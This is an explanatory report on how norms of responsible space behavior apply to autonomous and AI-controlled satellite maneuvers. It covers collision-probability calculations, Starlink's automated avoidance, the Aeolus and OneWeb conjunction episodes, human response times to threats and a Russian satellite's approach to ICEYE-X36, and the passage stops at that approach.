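# Extending Norms of Space Behavior to Autonomous and AI-Controlled Satellite Maneuvers

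## Satellite maneuvers, degrees of autonomy and rules of conduct in orbit

A satellite maneuver is a deliberate change of a satellite's orbit, usually made by firing a thruster. For most of the space age, people on the ground planned each maneuver and sent the command by radio. Software now plans maneuvers for many satellites, and on some it also fires the thruster without anyone approving that particular burn. When states negotiated the main space treaties in the 1960s and 1970s, they had little reason to ask who or what had chosen a maneuver. The question matters now because some rules of conduct may not work as well for a machine's choices as they do for a person's.

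### Why satellites maneuver

Most satellites fly in either low Earth orbit or geostationary orbit. *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security*, a glossary that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) compiled with the Secure World Foundation, defines low Earth orbit as altitudes below 2,000 km. Satellites there circle the Earth in roughly 90 minutes to two hours. They include the International Space Station, many imaging satellites and the large constellations, fleets that one operator runs as a single network, often to provide internet service. Geostationary orbit is a ring about 35,786 km above the equator. A satellite there circles once a day, matching the Earth's rotation, so it appears to stay above one spot, which suits telecommunications and weather satellites.

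Satellites drift from their intended orbits because thin air drags on those in low orbit and the Sun and Moon pull on those in geostationary orbit. Operators correct this drift with small, regular maneuvers called station-keeping. *Manoeuvre Detection and Estimation Based on Sensor and Orbital* reports more than 500 working satellites in geostationary orbit, most of which maneuver every one or two weeks.

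Satellites also maneuver to avoid collisions. Specialists call a predicted close approach between two objects a conjunction. They estimate the probability of collision (Pc) from the objects' predicted positions and the uncertainty in those positions. If Pc is too high, a satellite that can maneuver should do so.

In a close-approach operation, the operator deliberately flies one satellite near another to inspect, service, follow or threaten it. Refueling and repair depend on such approaches, and so would an orbital weapon that follows its target. Operators may therefore also maneuver satellites to evade a threat. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* opens with a hypothetical case in which an unexpected object closes on an American early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit.

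### What outsiders see, and when

Outside observers seldom see a satellite fire its thrusters. Analysts calculate its orbit from occasional radar and telescope measurements of its position. Most operators rely on a catalog of these orbits from US Space Command. NASA (2026) warns in its collision avoidance handbook that predictions based on the catalog alone leave out any maneuver an operator has planned but not announced.

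The delay after a maneuver comes partly from how orbits are calculated. Oltrogge, Cornelius and colleagues explain in *Addressing the Debilitating Effects of Maneuvers on SSA Accuracy and Timeliness* that older tracking systems take observations from a span of days or weeks and fit a single smooth orbit to them. If the satellite maneuvered during that span, the system averages its old and new orbits into one that it never flew. Recovery can take up to a week, so a satellite that maneuvers weekly may do so again before the catalog accurately reflects its last maneuver. Methods that update the estimate with every new observation recover faster.

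The size of the errors is harder to establish. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that one satellite that had maneuvered was more than 5,000 km from where the US military's trackers placed it. The figure came from COMSPOC, which supplies tracking services of the newer kind and employs most of the people who wrote the paper on maneuvers, so it has an interest in the comparison. The Space Force declined to comment before the study came out, though senior officials had already described their tracking systems as "lagging".

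An operator can let others know where its satellite will go by publishing an ephemeris, a table of predicted positions that includes planned maneuvers. NASA urges operators to do this and is not persuaded by the objection that such tables reveal trade secrets. But this works only for operators willing to disclose their satellites' movements.

### Automated, autonomous and AI-controlled

People often use these words interchangeably, which causes trouble when someone tries to write a rule. *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025) separates them roughly as follows.

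- An automated system follows fixed rules. A trigger arrives and a preprogrammed action follows. Early weather satellites broadcast their pictures this way, with no command from the ground.
- An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a fresh command, in conditions that its designers could not script in advance. Large constellations increasingly avoid collisions this way.
- An AI-controlled system does the same using learned models or AI planning. Kratos, a company that sells satellite ground systems, describes work by the firm Advanced Space and NASA on neural networks, which learn from examples, for station-keeping and maneuver planning on board the satellite.

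Frakes and colleagues are firm that the constellations' collision avoidance is not AI but classic deterministic algorithms, which always produce the same maneuver from the same inputs. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025), in *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, point out that no universally accepted definition of AI exists, and they count expert systems, which apply rules written by humans, as a narrow form of it. By that definition, some rule-based flight software might qualify as AI. A norm for "AI satellites" would therefore raise a dispute over which satellites it covered. Applying the norm instead to maneuvers that no person approved would avoid that dispute, though it might have other problems.

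### The human's place in the loop

A person's role in a maneuver is separate from how software plans it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the action. *Shifting Satellite Control Paradigms* (Poole, Bettinger and Reith, 2021) describes this as historically the dominant way to operate satellites. In the traditional routine that NASA describes, operators on the ground compute the maneuver, share the predicted path so others can check it for conjunctions, and only then command the burn.

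A human-on-the-loop system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy (2025)* outlines one such system, in which an operator supervises several satellites whose controllers learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score.

In a human-out-of-the-loop system, no person takes part in the action once the system is running. NASA notes that engineers can already design satellites that compute and execute maneuvers without notifying their own ground control.

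Any of the three kinds of system can be used with any of these arrangements. For example, a neural network may only suggest a burn for a flight controller to approve or reject, while a simple timer may fire a thruster with nobody monitoring it.

A person on the loop is supposed to be able to stop a burn, which requires knowing that it is coming, having a working link to the satellite, and having enough time to judge whether to intervene. If any of these is missing, the person is out of the loop in practice, even if the operator's procedures describe supervision. NASA advises that any automated system should let ground controllers pause or abort a planned maneuver, but this does not ensure that anyone will be in a position to do so.

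People still make decisions about a satellite's maneuvers when they are "out of the loop". Engineers chose the thresholds, and someone switched the system on. A commander or operator may also have permitted it in advance to take listed actions under stated conditions, which is called pre-authorization. That decision is made before the need for a particular maneuver arises and covers a whole class of maneuvers. Much of the disagreement about autonomous satellites is fundamentally about whether such a decision is enough.

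### One burn, many possible authors

An outside observer cannot see these differences. Suppose a thruster fires for ten seconds and raises a satellite's orbit by a few hundred meters. A flight controller may have ordered the burn, a timer may have triggered it, a collision-avoidance program may have calculated it, or a neural network may have selected it. The new orbit and the radar track are the same in every case.

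Analysts study a satellite's "pattern of life", its usual behavior, including station-keeping, and can infer from a break in the pattern that something has changed. But this doesn't show whether a person or a program is making the decisions, since either can keep to a schedule or depart from it. The public record doesn't show this either. NASA asks operators to keep two status entries up to date on the US tracking website, one for whether a satellite is active and one for whether it can maneuver, but neither covers who or what decides. A rule that depends on whether a human made the decision therefore depends on a fact that only the operator can currently establish.

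### Four sources of rules

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty legally binds states to act in space with due regard, which means taking account of other states' corresponding interests, and makes them responsible for what their companies do there. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found that the space treaties do not mention AI and that no binding rule explicitly addresses its use in orbit. The treaties' general duties still apply to satellites that carry AI.

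A norm of responsible behavior is a shared expectation about conduct in space that binds politically rather than legally. West and Azcárate Ortega (2022), in *Norms for Outer Space*, see such norms as a useful starting point that is insufficient alone but could lead to binding agreements later. How norms form is open to dispute. Dailey and Stilwell (2022), in *Are We Closer to Norms Than We Think?*, hold that a norm exists when actors demonstrate the expected behavior, whether or not they agreed to it. If so, the default settings of a large constellation's software may already be shaping norms, since thousands of satellites repeat the same behavior every day. Some states, however, find the term "responsible behaviour" vague and hard to verify, according to UNIDIR's lexicon.

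Technical guidelines are more specific. NASA's handbook, for example, supports requirements that bind NASA's own missions and offers the same practices to other operators as advice. It states that an operator whose satellites plan their own maneuvers should allow up to 16 hours for US Space Command to check a flight path before a burn, because Space Command checks submitted paths only once every eight hours and a file can just miss a round.

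Many states use national law to meet their treaty duty to oversee private companies. In the United States, commercial operators apply for licenses from agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission, which ask NASA to review applications. A regulator with the necessary legal authority can make a guideline binding on a company by including it as a license condition. Foreign operators can still ignore the guideline unless their own regulators also require it.

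### Safety and security

Diplomats also distinguish space safety, which concerns accidents such as a malfunction or a collision with debris, from space security, which concerns deliberate harm and, more broadly, keeping the peace and preventing an arms race. Space security includes counterspace actions, which are intended to deceive, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy another party's space system.

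The United Nations handles space safety and space security in separate bodies. The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) and the General Assembly's Fourth Committee deal with safety. The disarmament bodies, which are the Conference on Disarmament, the Disarmament Commission and the General Assembly's First Committee, deal with security. UNIDIR's *What's in a word?* (2023) gives a practical reason for the split: states can agree on safety measures without first settling security disputes that might block them.

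The separation is harder to maintain in orbit. According to the same commentary, missing information about a satellite's position makes accidental collisions more likely, but its owner gains a strategic advantage when others don't know its capabilities. An operator could also use a servicing satellite built for harmless work to damage another satellite. An observer who sees one satellite approach another may be unable to tell whether it is an error, an inspection or an attack, and so cannot be sure which set of rules applies.

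Autonomy in collision avoidance needs separate treatment from autonomy in military operations. An operator avoiding debris often has days of warning, but one facing a hostile approach may have far less. Both operators in a conjunction want to avoid a collision, an aim that military adversaries may not share. Commercial operators generally gain from publishing their plans, whereas armed forces may have good reasons to conceal theirs.

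### What a rule can require

The central question is which rules an operator and its state can still satisfy when no person chose a satellite's maneuver, and which rules require a person to have decided something, and when. The answer depends on whether a rule requires a result, a state of mind, a conversation or supervision.

A rule about results concerns only what happens in orbit. Dailey and Stilwell propose, for example, that a maneuvering object should give way to one that is not maneuvering. Whether a satellite complies does not depend on whether a person or software chose the burn. Such rules should be the easiest to extend to autonomous satellites, provided that engineers can express the required result in terms that software can compute.

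Liability for a collision in orbit depends on fault, and a security threat is by definition intentional. Fault and intent are much harder to establish than the maneuver itself because a thruster log doesn't record them. Someone has to look for them in a person or an organization, and Bratu and Azcárate Ortega expect AI to make this more difficult, since responsibility may lie with the operator, the developer or the state that licensed the launch.

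Other rules require communication, usually notification (telling others about an action) and consultation (discussing with them an action that may interfere with their activities). Software can send notices, but consultation is useful only if one side can still change its plans after hearing from the other, and a system that acts within minutes may not leave enough time for that.

Supervision depends most directly on people, though perhaps less than it first appears. A person could fulfill a duty to supervise without approving every burn, by watching each maneuver as it happens, keeping the power to abort, or reviewing the software at intervals. These are very different roles.

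A single rule can combine several of these requirements. When two active satellites are in a conjunction, NASA recommends that their operators contact each other, agree which satellite will move, and keep the other on its published path until the danger has passed. The maneuver should bring the probability of collision well below the usual threshold for action. Software can calculate such a maneuver without help, but the agreement has so far depended largely on people contacting one another. NASA doubts that this will scale as constellations grow and expects operators to need a more automated way to exchange maneuver plans.

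## How software decides to move a satellite out of danger

To avoid a collision, an operator has to learn of the danger, estimate it, decide whether to act, and move the satellite without creating a new danger. At the European Space Agency (ESA), analysts work on several of these steps. SpaceX lets the satellites in Starlink, the largest constellation, do most of them on their own.

### From tracking data to a new path

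NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with SpaceX, announced in 2021, sets out the standard process. *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC* (Schaus, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes the European version, which has much the same steps.

1. Operators upload their satellites' predicted paths, including planned maneuvers, to Space-Track.org, the US military's data-sharing website. A military squadron compares each path with its catalog, looking about a week ahead. SpaceX promised NASA at least three uploads a day.
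2. For each close pass, the squadron issues a conjunction data message. It gives the time of closest approach, the predicted separation, and the position and uncertainty of both objects. ESA processes these messages on the ground, while SpaceX sends them up to its satellites.
3. Software calculates Pc, the probability of collision. ESA's system does this twice, once from the message alone and once using ESA's own orbit for its satellite. A Starlink satellite does the calculation on board.
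4. Software compares Pc with a threshold that people chose earlier. At ESA, crossing the threshold gives people work to do. On a Starlink satellite, it leads to a maneuver.
5. ESA's software plots how Pc would change with the size and timing of a burn, and an analyst uses the plots to help choose one. A Starlink satellite typically makes a single burn along its direction of flight.
6. ESA's controllers send the commands from Germany. Starlink satellites fire by themselves, and in 2021 they did so about 12 hours before the closest approach.
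7. The operator publishes the new path and the squadron checks it. Until then, everyone else is working from the old one.

On a Starlink satellite, nobody has to act between the arrival of the warning and the burn. SpaceX automated this process gradually. In 2019 its ground controllers still double-checked the satellites' decisions, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. ESA has automated more slowly. In a 2021 case study, it described a team of experts available around the clock and several manual steps in designing each maneuver.

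### What the probability measures

The calculation behind Pc uses a flat plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion at the moment of closest approach. Analysts combine the two objects' position errors into one cloud of possible separations, and their two sizes into one disk. Pc is the share of the cloud that falls inside the disk. When the disk is small compared with the cloud, a short formula is accurate enough:

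Pc ≈ R²/(2σxσy) · exp[−½(μx²/σx² + μy²/σy²)]

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects. The predicted miss distance has components μx and μy along the plane's two axes, and σx and σy are the standard deviations of the combined position error along the same axes. The formula multiplies the Gaussian probability density at the point where the objects would meet, exp[−½(μx²/σx² + μy²/σy²)]/(2πσxσy), by the area of the disk, πR², and the two π's cancel.

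For a combined radius of 10 m, a predicted miss distance of 500 m, and an uncertainty of 200 m in both directions, the first factor is 100/80,000, or 0.00125. The exponent is −3.125, so the second factor is about 0.044. Multiplying the two gives a Pc of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 18,000.

If better tracking halves the uncertainty to 100 m, the first factor rises to 0.005, but the exponent drops to −12.5 and Pc falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. The predicted miss is still 500 m, so Pc falls by a factor of about 3,000 only because the tracking is better.

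As tracking worsens and the uncertainty grows beyond 200 m, Pc rises to a peak of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at roughly 350 m, then falls because the cloud becomes so spread out that little of it lies on the disk. At 2,000 m, Pc is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. A low Pc can therefore mean either that the objects will safely miss or that their positions are poorly known. One method listed by Schaus and colleagues guards against this ambiguity by scaling the uncertainty to the value that gives the highest Pc.

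The formula also assumes that the objects pass so quickly that their paths are practically straight. This assumption fails when they drift past each other slowly, so ESA's software cuts slow encounters into short slices and adds up the risk from each. Close-approach operations are usually slow, so the formula's Pc is a poor guide to their risk.

### Thresholds and 207,152 maneuvers

In the first example, with Pc at 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, an operator with a threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷ moves its satellite and one with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ does not. In the second, neither operator moves its satellite. The two operators agree about the risk in each case but differ in how much propellant and lost service they will accept to reduce it.

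The higher threshold, one in 10,000, is the usual industry figure and the one ESA used in 2019. SpaceX reported the lower one to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in July 2026, in a filing by its head of satellite policy. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *SpaceX Gen 1 and Gen 2 Status Report* (Goldman, 2026). The older generation made 65,137 of them and the newer one 142,015, for a combined average of one maneuver every 76 seconds. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance, so Pc may not have prompted every maneuver.

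The filing doesn't give a total for how many of these maneuvers involved other operators' working satellites. It lists only the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often. All ten were other operators' satellites, including four from the imaging company Satellogic, and together they account for 13,541 maneuvers, or 6.5%. If those ten still work, the true share involving working satellites must be at least somewhat higher. Outside standing agreements, other operators' satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times.

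The number of avoidance maneuvers is growing quickly. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports 148,696 in the previous half-year. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each maneuver leaves a risk of about one in a million, which adds up over a million maneuvers. At exactly that risk, a million maneuvers would carry a 63% chance of at least one collision. But one in a million is above SpaceX's own threshold, so a satellite left with that much risk should move again, and the average is presumably lower. Lewis's concern still holds, because even if every maneuver left a risk exactly at the threshold, a million of them would carry a 26% chance of at least one collision.

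Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, told Pultarova that changes in air drag make predictions so uncertain that satellites are often "dodging ghosts". A very low threshold makes this worse because even a little uncertainty can push a harmless pass above it. SpaceX is in effect using extra propellant to gain safety, and it has enough propellant to do so.

### Evidence, decision and authority

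In an automated system, a threshold can both define how much risk is too much and authorize the satellite to move. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, wants to separate these two functions. In Oktenli's words, software has "converted a measurement into a mandate" when it receives a warning, calculates Pc, compares it with the threshold and then acts.

Oktenli would divide the system into three layers. The evidence layer works out the two objects' likely positions and the size of the possible error. The decision layer weighs the available responses by their timing, their cost to the mission and the risk that would remain after each. The authority layer determines which classes of maneuver the system may start by itself, under what conditions, and who can veto, widen or end that permission.

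The evidence layer can produce the same Pc, such as 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, for two conjunctions that may call for different responses. It is sensible to dodge a dead rocket stage, but if the other object is a crewed spacecraft whose controllers may be about to move it, the sensible response may be to contact them.

Oktenli does not want a person to approve every burn, and thinks such a rule could be dangerous given the size of today's fleets. Operators could pre-authorize small, reversible corrections. Larger deviations, or cases where the other side's intent is unclear, would need stronger evidence, coordination or fresh human approval. The software would be permitted to do less as its data got worse.

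The argument is mostly conceptual. Oktenli cites no accident caused by merged layers and credits SpaceX with investing substantially in safety. SpaceX could reply that its engineers granted the authority deliberately when they set the threshold. That may be true, but SpaceX's report to the FCC discloses only the threshold, not who can suspend the permission. Another operator needs to know this when it wants to move first. The issue was central to two episodes from Starlink's early years.

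### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In late August 2019, US tracking data suggested that ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus would pass dangerously close to Starlink 44 on Monday, September 2. ESA (2019) published its account the day after the pass. Its analysts contacted SpaceX on Wednesday, August 28, and SpaceX replied within a day that it had no plan to act. On Thursday evening, the collision probability passed ESA's threshold of one in 10,000, and ESA prepared a maneuver to raise Aeolus by 350 m. ESA sent the commands on Sunday, when the probability was about one in 1,000. Aeolus fired its thrusters on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted encounter.

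SpaceX's account agrees with most of this. In a statement included in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, the company put the risk on August 28 at about one in 50,000 and said that both sides had judged a maneuver unnecessary. The estimate later rose to 1.69 × 10⁻³, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the on-call operator from seeing ESA's further messages. It was also a U.S. holiday weekend. SpaceX said that if the operator had seen the messages, the company would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

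Neither ESA's nor SpaceX's account supports a news report's claim, attributed to unnamed sources, that SpaceX had "refused" to move. ESA said no one was at fault and that the early contact had helped, because it could then act knowing the Starlink satellite would stay on its path. By 2021 ESA's director of operations, Rolf Densing, was blunter. He told reporters that it had been a close call and that "coordination did not work very well", but added that SpaceX had been very cooperative since.

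The messaging failed here, not the automation, which was switched off. SpaceX was lowering Starlink 44 to test its propulsion, and at the time it used automatic avoidance only on satellites in their operational orbits. There was also no agreed rule for when one side goes silent, so ESA assumed that silence meant no change. That worked because the satellite could move only on a person's command. It would be a bad assumption with today's Starlink settings, since even the first estimate of the collision risk, one in 50,000, is about seventy times the threshold at which the satellite moves by itself.

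### OneWeb-0178 and Starlink-1546

By the spring of 2021 the automation was on, but a different problem arose. OneWeb, a rival internet constellation, was raising a newly launched satellite through the altitude of Starlink-1546. OneWeb said the US military had warned it on March 30 that the two satellites would pass 60 m apart on April 3, with a 1.3% chance of collision.

According to the hour-by-hour chronology SpaceX gave the FCC, as reported by Goldman (2021), OneWeb wrote on April 1 and SpaceX answered within minutes. The companies held two calls on April 2. In the first, SpaceX offered to maneuver manually, and both agreed to wait for the next warning message. By the second, the military had still sent no new message, and SpaceX wanted to keep waiting. OneWeb needed more time to plan a burn, so it decided to move its own satellite without waiting and asked SpaceX to turn off automatic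 avoidance on Starlink-1546, which SpaceX did. By the time OneWeb's satellite maneuvered the next morning, the risk had already dropped below any usual threshold. The two satellites passed 1,120 m apart.

OneWeb's account differed from SpaceX's and varied over time. SpaceNews reported in April 2021 that OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, first told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled the system so that OneWeb could maneuver safely. That matches SpaceX's chronology. McLaughlin later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision and so had switched the system off. SpaceX said that, at a meeting with the FCC, OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb denied making the offer and stood by its account.

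SpaceX and OneWeb both had reasons to shape the account in their favor. SpaceX was asking the FCC for permission to lower the orbits of 2,825 satellites, and OneWeb was among the opponents. But SpaceX's account is more believable on the central point, because its chronology is detailed, OneWeb took part in the exchanges it describes, and McLaughlin's earlier statement agrees with it on why the system was turned off.

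Poor data probably contributed to the alarming 1.3% figure. SpaceX says OneWeb acknowledged that it was understating the uncertainty in its predicted paths, which can inflate the calculated risk. Under the formula above, cutting the stated uncertainty from 200 m to 50 m raises Pc from about 0.1% to about 1% for two objects with a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss of 60 m.

The operators answered quickly and agreed on who would move, but the warning messages were slow to arrive. The problem was how the automation normally worked. Starlink-1546 would have made any burn about 12 hours before the closest approach, probably after OneWeb had fixed its own plan, and its software could not factor in a promise made by phone. The only safe option was for a person to withdraw the satellite's permission to move. In Oktenli's terms, SpaceX changed the authority layer but not the evidence or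 the threshold.

The case has since become an example of automation moving too fast for diplomacy. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, says the satellites came dangerously close and argues that automated avoidance involves "split-second decisions" that leave no time for consultation. The episode supports that argument poorly. The satellites passed more than a kilometer apart, the companies had two days to talk, and the system they were worried about acted half a day ahead. Time ran short mainly because OneWeb's planning was slow and the data were late.

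### How one maneuver spoils another operator's forecast

OneWeb was concerned that both satellites would move. If each climbs by a similar amount, they can recreate the risk of collision. A maneuver also disrupts the plans of operators who were not involved in the original conjunction.

A small burn can put a satellite kilometers from its forecast position within hours. Raising the satellite's average altitude by 100 m makes each orbit take slightly longer, so it falls behind the forecast by about 940 m per revolution (3π times the change in altitude), or roughly 7 km after 12 hours. Until its operator publishes a new path and the military checks it, another fleet's software may overlook a real conjunction with that satellite or maneuver to avoid one that would not have happened.

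Even when a single operator has all the data, Schaus and colleagues report, avoiding one conjunction sometimes pushes a later one above the threshold. Their analysts then adjust the maneuver by hand until every conjunction is acceptable, and ESA wants software that would solve for all of them at once. When separate fleets are involved, neither operator knows what the other is about to do. Oktenli warns that one fleet's maneuver could prompt another fleet to maneuver, which would create new conjunctions, though a cascade is not inevitable. The risk is plausible but so far theoretical, and none of the avoidance failures that SpaceX reported for the half-year was of this kind.

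### Agreeing in advance who moves

The simplest remedy is for one side to promise not to maneuver. Under its agreement with SpaceX, NASA keeps its spacecraft on their planned paths, and Starlink satellites move around them. NASA said this was so that the two would not "inadvertently maneuver into one another".

More of the agreement's text covers exceptions than the rule itself. If a Starlink satellite has a launch or propulsion problem, NASA may have to move instead, and SpaceX must promptly mark any satellite that can no longer maneuver. If NASA needs to make an unscreened maneuver within 24 hours, it must contact SpaceX, and it must give at least eight hours' notice of emergency changes. Both sides promise only "reasonable efforts", and the agreement creates no new legal claims. NASA later signed a similar flight-safety agreement with AST & Science, a company planning a constellation of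 very large satellites.

SpaceX uses another arrangement, which it calls "time-domain deconfliction", for satellites that pass through Starlink's altitudes on their way elsewhere. The passing satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision while the encounter is still far off, and the Starlink satellite takes over as the encounter approaches. If the passing satellite fails to act, the Starlink satellite still can. The operators do not have to talk each time, but Goldman concedes that, as a result, nobody can accurately count how often the other side moved.

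Under both arrangements, people agree once on who gives way, and software applies that agreement thousands of times. The instruction to stay on a published path is easy to program, but a universal rule on who gives way would be harder to write. Steph Earle, who led space traffic work at the US Federal Aviation Administration, argued in 2019 that operators of two maneuverable satellites should work out the most efficient solution themselves, because maneuvers use fuel and shorten a satellite's life.

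An agreement also requires both operators to cooperate. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often do not share predicted paths or contact details, while China has complained that its space station had to avoid Starlink satellites twice in 2021. When SpaceX cannot reach an operator about a serious conjunction, it moves its own satellite. This is workable with one very large, very cautious fleet, but if two such fleets do not communicate, both might decide to move.

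### Who supplies the warnings

Automated avoidance depends on receiving accurate and timely messages. SpaceX reported 22 cases in the half-year in which a satellite failed to reduce a risk as intended. Radar tracking of the other object was inconsistent in 12 of them. Five others involved newly launched satellites that nobody had yet screened properly. Two involved maneuvering satellites whose operators had supplied inaccurate predictions or none, and in the remaining three an outage at Space-Track.org delayed the warning. SpaceX classified these cases itself and attributed none of them to its own software. By October 2026 it was calling unshared path data the main collision hazard in low Earth orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026).

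The US Commerce Department is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) to take over the military's warning service for civil and private operators. In 2025 the department's budget proposal cut TraCSS's funding to zero on the grounds that private industry could do the job, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program* reported. An executive order in December 2025 began to phase out the military's free warnings in favor of a fee-based civil model, according to SatNews (2026). TraCSS was still a pilot project in August, according to Jewett (2026) in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*.

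The Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* page listed 87 pilot organizations in October 2026, with more than 11,380 satellites in total. SpaceX is one of them and has more than 10,000 satellites, so it probably accounts for most of that total. In August, it also expanded its own free warning service (SatNews, *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*, 2026). Smaller operators may soon get some of their warnings from SpaceX, whose satellites they most often need to avoid.

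TraCSS comes "as is", with no guarantee of error-free data or uninterrupted access. Oktenli argues that such a service should include the age and source of its data in every alert and leave the decision to move to the operator. Operators whose software moves a satellite automatically when it receives an alert make that decision in advance.

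## How much time a person has when another satellite approaches

ESA had five days to decide what to do about Aeolus, and OneWeb had four to deal with the Starlink satellite in its path. Military operators worry about much shorter warnings, because an attacker chooses when to act and has no reason to give notice. If there is too little time for a person to decide, requiring a human decision in effect prevents the operator from defending the satellite.

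The June 2026 essay in The Space Review about an object closing on an American early-warning satellite calls autonomy "an absolute physical necessity". In its scenario, the satellite has "mere seconds" to evade or use countermeasures, and a "massive light-time delay" separates it from its controllers. An operator would have to see the threat, analyze the geometry, get approval through the chain of command and transmit an order, and by then it would be too late. The essay gives no figures for any of these steps, but simple calculations supply several of them.

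### A quarter of a second

Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km per second. A signal's round trip between a geostationary satellite and a station directly beneath it, 35,786 km away, takes 0.24 seconds. For a station at the edge of the satellite's view, nearly 41,700 km away, the round trip takes 0.28 seconds. A person takes about that long to press a button after seeing a light. The essay's wording would suit a spacecraft at Mars, where a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel one way.

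A geostationary satellite is also among the easiest to reach. It stays in view of the same ground stations, so controllers with a working link can send it a command at any time. A signal to a satellite in low Earth orbit takes only milliseconds, but the satellite is out of any one station's view most of the time.

The human steps in the essay's list can take longer than the time available to respond to the threat. But they would take just as long if radio were instantaneous, so the problem is how people organize the decision.

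The essay's argument about jamming is stronger. If an attacker cuts the link, the delay "stretches into practical infinity" and nobody on the ground can intervene. But operators can prepare by deciding beforehand whether the satellite should stay put, cover its sensors, or make a burn they have already approved when it loses the link. A fixed rule may be enough to carry out the pre-authorized response.

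### From detection to burn

The response time has six parts, and onboard software can shorten only some of them.

1. Detection. Someone has to notice that the other object has moved. A notice in the New Zealand Defence Force's *OIA 2026 5654 JCO information* (2026) gives a rough idea of the lag. The Joint Commercial Operations cell, a US-led group that tracks satellites with commercial data, had confirmed a maneuver by what was probably a Russian weather satellite, four days after its launch. The summary carries the time 19:00 UTC, and the cell published it at 22:08. Nobody was in a hurry over a weather satellite, so three hours is not the best the cell can do.
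2. Contact. A satellite 550 km up stays above one station's horizon for at most 12 minutes of each 96-minute orbit, and on some orbits it misses the station entirely. Operators with many stations, or with relay satellites, wait less.
3. Assessment. Analysts have to work out where the object is going and why. More time helps with the first question but may do nothing for the second.
4. Approval. This is the least known part, since armed forces have little reason to publish how long it takes. It may be minutes if an officer with authority is on shift, and far longer if the decision has to reach a minister.
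5. Command. Sending an order takes seconds. Planning the burn and checking it against other satellites takes longer, and the routine US military check can take up to 16 hours, so an operator in an emergency would probably skip it.
6. Burn. A chemical thruster with a force of one newton changes the speed of a 90 kg satellite by 1 m/s in 90 seconds. A small electric thruster with a hundredth of a newton takes two and a half hours.

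The total might be ten or fifteen minutes if an experienced crew is already watching, has a link to the satellite and has an officer available. With the three-hour detection lag, one missed ground pass and an electric thruster, the total is about seven hours, not counting any time spent deciding what to do. Onboard software removes the wait for contact and, if someone has granted permission in advance, the wait for approval. It doesn't shorten the time the thruster needs to move the satellite, and it speeds up detection only if the satellite has its own sensors or a steady supply of tracking data.

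### What early warning saves

Acting early saves propellant, for example when an operator wants a satellite at an altitude of 550 km to be 1 km ahead of or behind where it would otherwise have been.

| When the satellite burns | Change of speed needed |
|---|---|
| 24 hours ahead | 0.4 cm/s |
| 12 hours ahead | 0.8 cm/s |
| One orbit (96 minutes) ahead | 6 cm/s |
| 5 minutes ahead | 3.6 m/s |

The first three rows follow from a short derivation. If a satellite moving at speed v speeds up by a small amount Δv, the average radius of its orbit grows by a fraction 2Δv/v. By Kepler's third law, the time it takes to complete an orbit grows by one and a half times that fraction, or 3Δv/v. Over a time t, the satellite therefore falls behind where it would have been by 3Δv/v of the distance vt, or about 3Δv·t. Moving it 1,000 m in twelve hours (43,200 seconds) takes a Δv of 1,000 m / (3 × 43,200 s),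 or about 0.0077 m/s.

Five minutes is too short for this lag to build up. At first the satellite pulls ahead by its extra speed multiplied by the time, so moving 1 km ahead in 300 seconds would take 3.3 m/s. The full expression, 4Δv·sin(nt)/n − 3Δv·t, where n is 2π divided by the orbital period, gives 3.6 m/s. About 19 minutes after the burn the two terms cancel, and the satellite is level along the track with where it would have been without the burn, but more than a kilometer higher for every meter per second it gained.

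A satellite with enough propellant for 100 m/s could make about 13,000 dodges if it made each one 12 hours ahead, but only 27 if it made each one five minutes ahead. This is a good reason to decide early, whether a person or software makes the decision. The reason applies fully only when the approaching object can't follow the satellite, as with debris. If a satellite dodges a pursuer 12 hours ahead by changing its velocity by less than a centimeter per second, the pursuer can follow with a change of about the same size.

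### Kosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36

In October 2026, a Russian satellite carried out such a pursuit of ICEYE-X36, a US-registered radar imaging satellite of about 90 kg. ICEYE-X36 belongs to a fleet of more than 70 run by the Finnish company ICEYE, whose customers include Ukraine's defense ministry.

Russia launched a group of satellites on April 16. In late May, four of them adjusted their orbits to match the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, according to *Checkmate?* (2026), a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. They stayed roughly aligned with it through the summer. According to Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026), one of them, Kosmos 2612, raised its orbit considerably on September 29 and largely reversed the change on October 11. Several smaller burns between October 13 and 15 lined it up with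 its target, and it made its closest pass on October 17.

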